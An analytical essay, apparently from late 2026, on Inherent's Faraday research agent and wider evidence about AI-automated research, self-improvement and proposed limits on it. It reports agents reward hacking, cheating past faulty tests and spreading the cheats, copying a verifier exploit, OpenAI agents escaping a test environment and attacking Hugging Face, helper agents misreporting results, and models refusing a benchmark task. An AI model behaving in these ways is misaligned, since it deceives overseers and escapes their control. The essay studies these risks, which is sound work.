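Inherent argues that tests a computer can check are vulnerable to reward hacking because developers have to write them in advance, which makes them a fixed target. For instance, an agent might discover that a program can pass by returning the expected answers without calculating them. A judge that examines the whole attempt afterwards can reject a trick that nobody predicted, so Inherent calls this kind of judging "a moving target".

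The argument is plausible for crude tricks, but the target moves less than it implies. Faraday attempted the same tasks repeatedly, and the judge always scored the same five qualities, so training could still teach Faraday to produce whatever this judge happened to reward. Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways.

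Inherent's own scores give the claim little support. Faraday only matched Claude on scientific integrity, although it had trained with a judge that rewarded integrity and Claude had not. Faraday's standing instructions also had an extra warning that fabricated results "will score 0".

High integrity scores may have been so easy to get that they didn't distinguish between good agents. When Claude rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt using the judge's feedback, it described integrity as "largely solved" and attributed most of the remaining losses to other problems. If several agents score near the maximum, a tie is little help in predicting which would behave better under more temptation.

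A direct test would be to train two copies of Qwen on the same tasks, one with the hindsight judge and one with a fixed automatic test, and then give both copies new tasks that are easy to cheat on. Inherent has not done this. It says only that its approach "may" reduce the incentive to cheat, and that it "remains to be seen" whether the benefit would last as training grows.

### How cheating spreads between agents

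An agent that supervises others has to do more than recognise cheating. In November 2026, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reported 17 experiments, with a total of 20,111 agents, on how agents react to one another's cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions banned writing code to get around the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete.

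Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives its results from several of them.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with no earlier work to look at, after being told that passing code is accepted | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

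The last row matters most for Inherent. The reviewer, another copy of the same model, approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is encouraging for Inherent's idea of one model checking another. But its rejections did not stop the cheats from spreading, since 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

Vaid suggests two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and the cheat itself shows other agents a method that works. If the cheat is rejected, the permission is gone, but other agents can still see the method. He found some evidence for the first explanation inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with open weights. When the model saw an accepted cheat, its internal activity moved about halfway towards the pattern produced by telling it that cheating was allowed. An unlabelled cheat moved it about a third of the way, though the margins of error overlap. Inherent could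 run the same analysis on Faraday but not on Codex.

Codex normally continues its earlier session in the same folder, so a shortcut that Faraday has rejected may remain in its context. Vaid's results suggest that starting a fresh session might help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. A fresh agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

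Explaining the problem early also helped. When a team's record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate, and to 2 after two warnings. But in another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. This suggests that a supervisor should check work before anyone builds on it and explain any rejection.

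These results do not transfer directly to Faraday. Vaid's agents were mostly teammates, whereas Faraday gives Codex orders. He planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test that an honest agent could not pass. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

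Google DeepMind saw cheating spread among 100 agents working on 71 open mathematics problems, though it had not planted any. One agent found a flaw in the system that checked the answers, and others copied the exploit through a shared library, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*. Some agents objected without human prompting. The agents had a channel for reporting problems, but nobody was actively watching it.

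### The limits on Faraday

In the paper's ethics statement, Inherent accepts that AI able to automate or speed up research could help malicious people and increase the dangers from misaligned systems, whose aims conflict with what people want. It chose computer-only tasks that it judged unlikely to cause harm, limited Faraday's time and computing power, and gave it no access to laboratory equipment. Inherent also says people should keep learning to replicate papers themselves and inspect the results of agents like Faraday.

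These are reasonable precautions for small experiments, but the limits on time and computing also had other purposes. Inherent explains elsewhere in the paper that short tasks made training faster and taught a useful skill. It relaxed both limits when it tested Faraday on full-size experiments.

Faraday also had internet access, which makes the other limits less reassuring. Kahn reports that in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Faraday is a much weaker model and there is no sign that it did anything similar, but the incident shows why what an agent can connect to matters as well as its task. The ethics statement does not mention any test of whether Faraday could assist with harmful research.

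### Should labs try to improve themselves?

Those precautions cover one experiment, but Inherent plans for the whole lab to keep improving itself. Clark argues that improvements in systems like Faraday make it more likely that AI will soon be able to build itself. Replicating a figure is still far from that, but an AI building itself would also have to choose and check experiments.

Supporters of self-improving labs expect large benefits. Rosenberg reports that a growing number of AI leaders believe self-improvement will be the main route from today's AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Recursive Superintelligence*, the venture capital firm GV explains its investment in a lab of that name by arguing that AI is made of code and can now write code itself. Sakana AI says self-improving systems should be able to advance on a national computing budget, without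 the resources of the largest technology companies. If so, more countries and smaller labs could take part, and power over AI would be less concentrated.

But that would make the technology harder to control, because more organisations would have to agree on any limit and more sites would need checking. Inherent's status as a public benefit corporation does not solve this, since it affects only Inherent's own directors.

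The main safety argument for moving quickly is that defenders need powerful AI too. Pachocki called this the strongest reason he saw to keep training much smarter models quickly. But he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI, which already uses agents to speed up its own research, admitted in September that it did not know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

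Kahn calls Pachocki's reasoning circular because it offers more powerful AI as the answer to the danger of powerful AI. A careful lab may need defences against systems that others build, so the reasoning is not entirely circular. But that need justifies work on defence, whereas Inherent's stated aim is scientific discovery. To use this argument, Inherent would have to show that its work helps defenders more than it hastens the danger.

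On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

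Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, and what would happen if one did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, since a duty to prove safety first could stop a lab that had no proof, but it is fair about the current proposal because nobody would have the job of judging the proof.

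OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next at each of N positions, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better.

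Faraday shows a weakness in this measure. Inherent trained it to direct experiments and penalized it for moving too far from the original Qwen model's predictions, so its perplexity is probably close to Qwen's. Codex's model did not change. Yet the trained pair did much better at replication than the untrained pair. A limit based on each model's perplexity could therefore miss improvements that come from teaching models to work together, the kind Inherent is trying to make.

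## Evidence on AI researchers up to December 2026

Inherent is not known to have produced a new paper, model or product, or formed a new partnership, since its August paper. The latest dated news item about the company is from 23 August, when Four Signals' *London-based Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni and with $50M in seed funding* (2026) listed a TechCrunch article by Anna Heim about the trained Faraday agent. Inherent was still advertising jobs in late October.

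Over the same months, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI superseded Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two rival models in Inherent's comparison. None of the newer models has a known score on Replica, and outsiders can't easily produce one because Inherent has not released the tasks.

Inherent is betting that AI agents can already do most of the engineering in research but lack scientific judgement, and that a small lab can train them to have that judgement. The best new evidence on this comes from other groups.

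### Six days to answer one question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet published, so the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper had spent months on the question, and they graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

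They did this with two questions, one about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, and the other about how to build a detector that warns when the tables of data given to a model differ from what was expected. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 for its own model calls, a separate allowance for GPUs and full internet access.

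The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The only technical fault that needed human help was a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The original authors gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with good ideas, which both sets of authors found similar to their own early approaches, but problems began when the agents tested them. In the persona study, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five hours. In the detector study, it tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected all of them within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one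 of the original authors, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

Criticism did not help the agents much. They could get reviews of their drafts from other AI tools and from a copy of themselves that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, the copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

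GPT-5.5 also tended to stop early in Inherent's August tests. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector study with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether another model and harness would do better. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, they restarted it with a fresh review. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best one properly. It found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but even with more persistence it made most of the same mistakes on this open-ended question.

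The study also reports five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers, caught all five before the final draft. A general model without special training can therefore do some of the checking that Inherent trained Faraday to do.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. Still, the grades were so low that moderate bias would not have changed the verdict.

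The finding about AI reviewers may be the most useful one for Inherent. If reviewers can recognise bad research more reliably than agents can avoid producing it, developers could use them to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, much as Inherent did with its judge. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### Eight problems with a clear score

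In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported a much better result for AI. The paper defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and its test covers the last two.

The model being tested plays the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and never sees code. A second agent, the Coder, runs each experiment on a single H100 chip and reports back. The Coder is always Opus 4.8, so differences between models should come from their choice of experiments. Inherent divides the work between Faraday and Codex in nearly the same way.

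Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret, but they published one that they had left out of the test. In that task, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model, which must then predict clean text in every language. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how many tokens to give each language, which pages to discard and how often to repeat the Zulu. It receives a score after each submission and has 40 hours of GPU time in total.

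To compare a model with a human expert, Jaffe and Sherburn use a compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach score } s}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach score } s}$$

Here s is the worse of the two final scores. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach s and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model takes all 40 hours and the expert takes 10, it is 0.25.

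Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It beat a baseline made up of the best human attempt at each task. There were 24 experts in all, but if each did one task, that baseline was the best of only three attempts per task on average. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that. Their final scores, measured against the expert's, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models have quickly become more efficient at matching an expert's result but have improved more slowly at surpassing it.

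The experts still had some advantages. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Faraday did repeat its experiments in one hand-picked case, the GNoME replication, so Inherent's training may have taught it a habit that stronger models lacked.

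Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' submissions for originality, and it found that none had a component new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce any either. Most people and most of the stronger runs combined known methods, which may be all that a task of this length rewards.

### Why the results differ

The two studies' results must differ mostly because the tests involve different tasks, not just because of newer models. Opus 4.8 was close to expert level on TasteVal, with a compute multiplier of 0.84, but far below it in the other study, where it wrote both rejected papers.

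| | Replica | TasteVal | Shadow evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A paper with one figure missing | A problem and a way to score answers | A research question |
| Feedback during the work | Only its own results | A score for each submission | Reviews from AI tools |
| Where judgement matters most | Filling in missing details and running a fair test | Choosing experiments that raise the score quickly | Deciding what would answer the question and when to start again |
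| Who grades the result | An AI judge | A program | Authors of the original paper |

On TasteVal, a bad idea gets a bad score, and the Researcher can try another. An agent with only a question has to work out whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small. Opus 4.8 repeatedly misjudged this. The human standard was also higher in the shadow evaluation, because the authors had worked for months, while TasteVal's experts had the same 40 GPU hours as the models.

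Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score mattered by hiding it on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 usually built its own measure from public data, intended to resemble the hidden test. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, but it is what one would expect if current models are better at improving a given measure than at deciding what to measure.

Inherent's tasks fall between the two. Faraday gets no score while it works, but the paper supplies the question, which makes its job much easier than the one Opus 4.8 failed at.

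### Who chooses the question

Index Ventures argued in May that AI struggles most with finding questions worth asking. People supplied the problem in both studies, so the results don't settle whether that is still true.

Anthropic came closer with a test called TASTE, which is separate from TasteVal. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Even in this test, the model only chooses between two proposals that an AI has already written.

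It also shows how hard it would be to train this kind of judgement. The researchers' first ratings matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their ratings and the low-confidence ones were dropped. A lab that rewarded an agent for matching one expert's first impression would train it mostly on noise.

AI can make a real discovery without choosing the question. In 2026, for example, a language model solved the unit-distance problem, which Erdős had posed.

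### AI research at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI speeds up a working laboratory, which benchmarks can't show, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staffing.

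METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence is that an index combining many benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

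METR tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers.

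Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger increase in how fast people work. Better models come from both better algorithms and more computing power. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier growth, they would need to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

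Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

$$\text{algorithmic progress}\propto\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experimental compute}}$$

Cotra estimates that, with the same number of chips, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. She raises the tripling figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. Cotra's estimate depends on several rough assumptions, and she calls it very uncertain.

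Under the same formula, if AI made Inherent's researchers ten times as productive, their algorithmic progress would be only about three times as fast unless they could also run more experiments. Inherent is a small lab with far fewer chips than Anthropic, which limits how many experiments it can run.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. Few six-month trends can be trusted that far ahead, and the last tasks that people hand over may be the hardest.

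In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report fast progress in publicly available models and say that this progress is becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

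These findings support Inherent's premise that a lab can use AI to speed up its own research, but they weaken the claim that this requires a new kind of lab. In May, Index Ventures predicted that adding AI to old ways of working would bring only incremental gains, but Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace without being founded around Inherent's ideas. Anthropic may have reorganised its research in the process. That would partly support the claim, but it would also mean that an established lab can make the change.

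Another difficulty for Inherent is that keeping people involved in the work, as it wants to, may require a lab to give up some speed. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into an economic model of self-improvement by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs every experiment and the lab spends nothing on human researchers, progress sustains itself for most of the parameter values that Cunningham's team considers plausible. If a third of spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them if experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation.

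### General models or a trained supervisor

The evidence may mean that general models are acquiring scientific judgement by themselves, which would leave little for Inherent to add. The multiplier on TasteVal rose from 0.84 for Opus 4.8 to 2.3 for Opus 5.5. Faraday's average lead over Opus 4.8 on unfamiliar papers was only 6%. The two scales can't be converted into each other, but a single new model could easily eliminate a lead of that size. Jaffe and Sherburn also think the big labs may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, so progress could speed up if they start.

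More thinking may also improve judgement somewhat. Jaffe and Sherburn changed the harness so that Opus 5.0 could not sit idle during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. The model then started predicting results and setting conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, although the interval includes zero, and each run cost 53% more.

Inherent's paper left open whether Faraday did well simply because one agent planned and another wrote the code. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed a copy of itself and 0.80 when it did everything alone, and working alone cost about half as much. The difference between the multipliers is well within chance, which makes Faraday's training a more likely source of its lead. The result also suggests that a capable model gains nothing from a supervisor whose judgement is no better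 than its own.

According to i-SCOOP, Inherent expects scientific judgement, and therefore a trained supervisor, to become more valuable as coding agents improve. Consistent with this, Faraday scored higher when it switched to a better agent. The shadow evaluation also fits this view, because the agents could do the engineering but poor judgement spoiled the result. A supervisor that prevented those mistakes would make the engineering more useful.

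That works only while the supervisor's judgement is better than the coding agent's. GPT-5.5 did worse when the untrained Qwen model supervised it than it did alone, and the trained Faraday could eventually hold back a newer coding agent in the same way. Inherent could retrain on a better base model, but a larger lab could apply the published method to a much stronger one.

Inherent also depends on other companies for its coding agent. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell. The company that owns the best coding agent might therefore not let Inherent use it, even if Faraday would benefit from it.

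The evidence now favours general models on problems with a fixed question and a clear score. It favours neither side on open-ended questions, because the general models tested so far did badly and Inherent has not tested Faraday on any.

TasteVal could compare Faraday directly with other models, because its Researcher writes no code and Inherent trained Faraday for that job. Jaffe and Sherburn could test Faraday, the original Qwen model and Opus 5.5 as the Researcher, first with the usual Coder and then with a stronger one. If Faraday beat Qwen but did much worse than Opus 5.5, the training would have worked, but general models would still have overtaken it. If Faraday beat Opus 5.5, and its lead grew with the stronger Coder, Inherent would have good evidence for its bet. Faraday might need a better harness first, because a TasteVal run can last five days.

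Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those models still abandon good ideas after one weak experiment, a lab that can train models not to do this will have an improvement it can sell.
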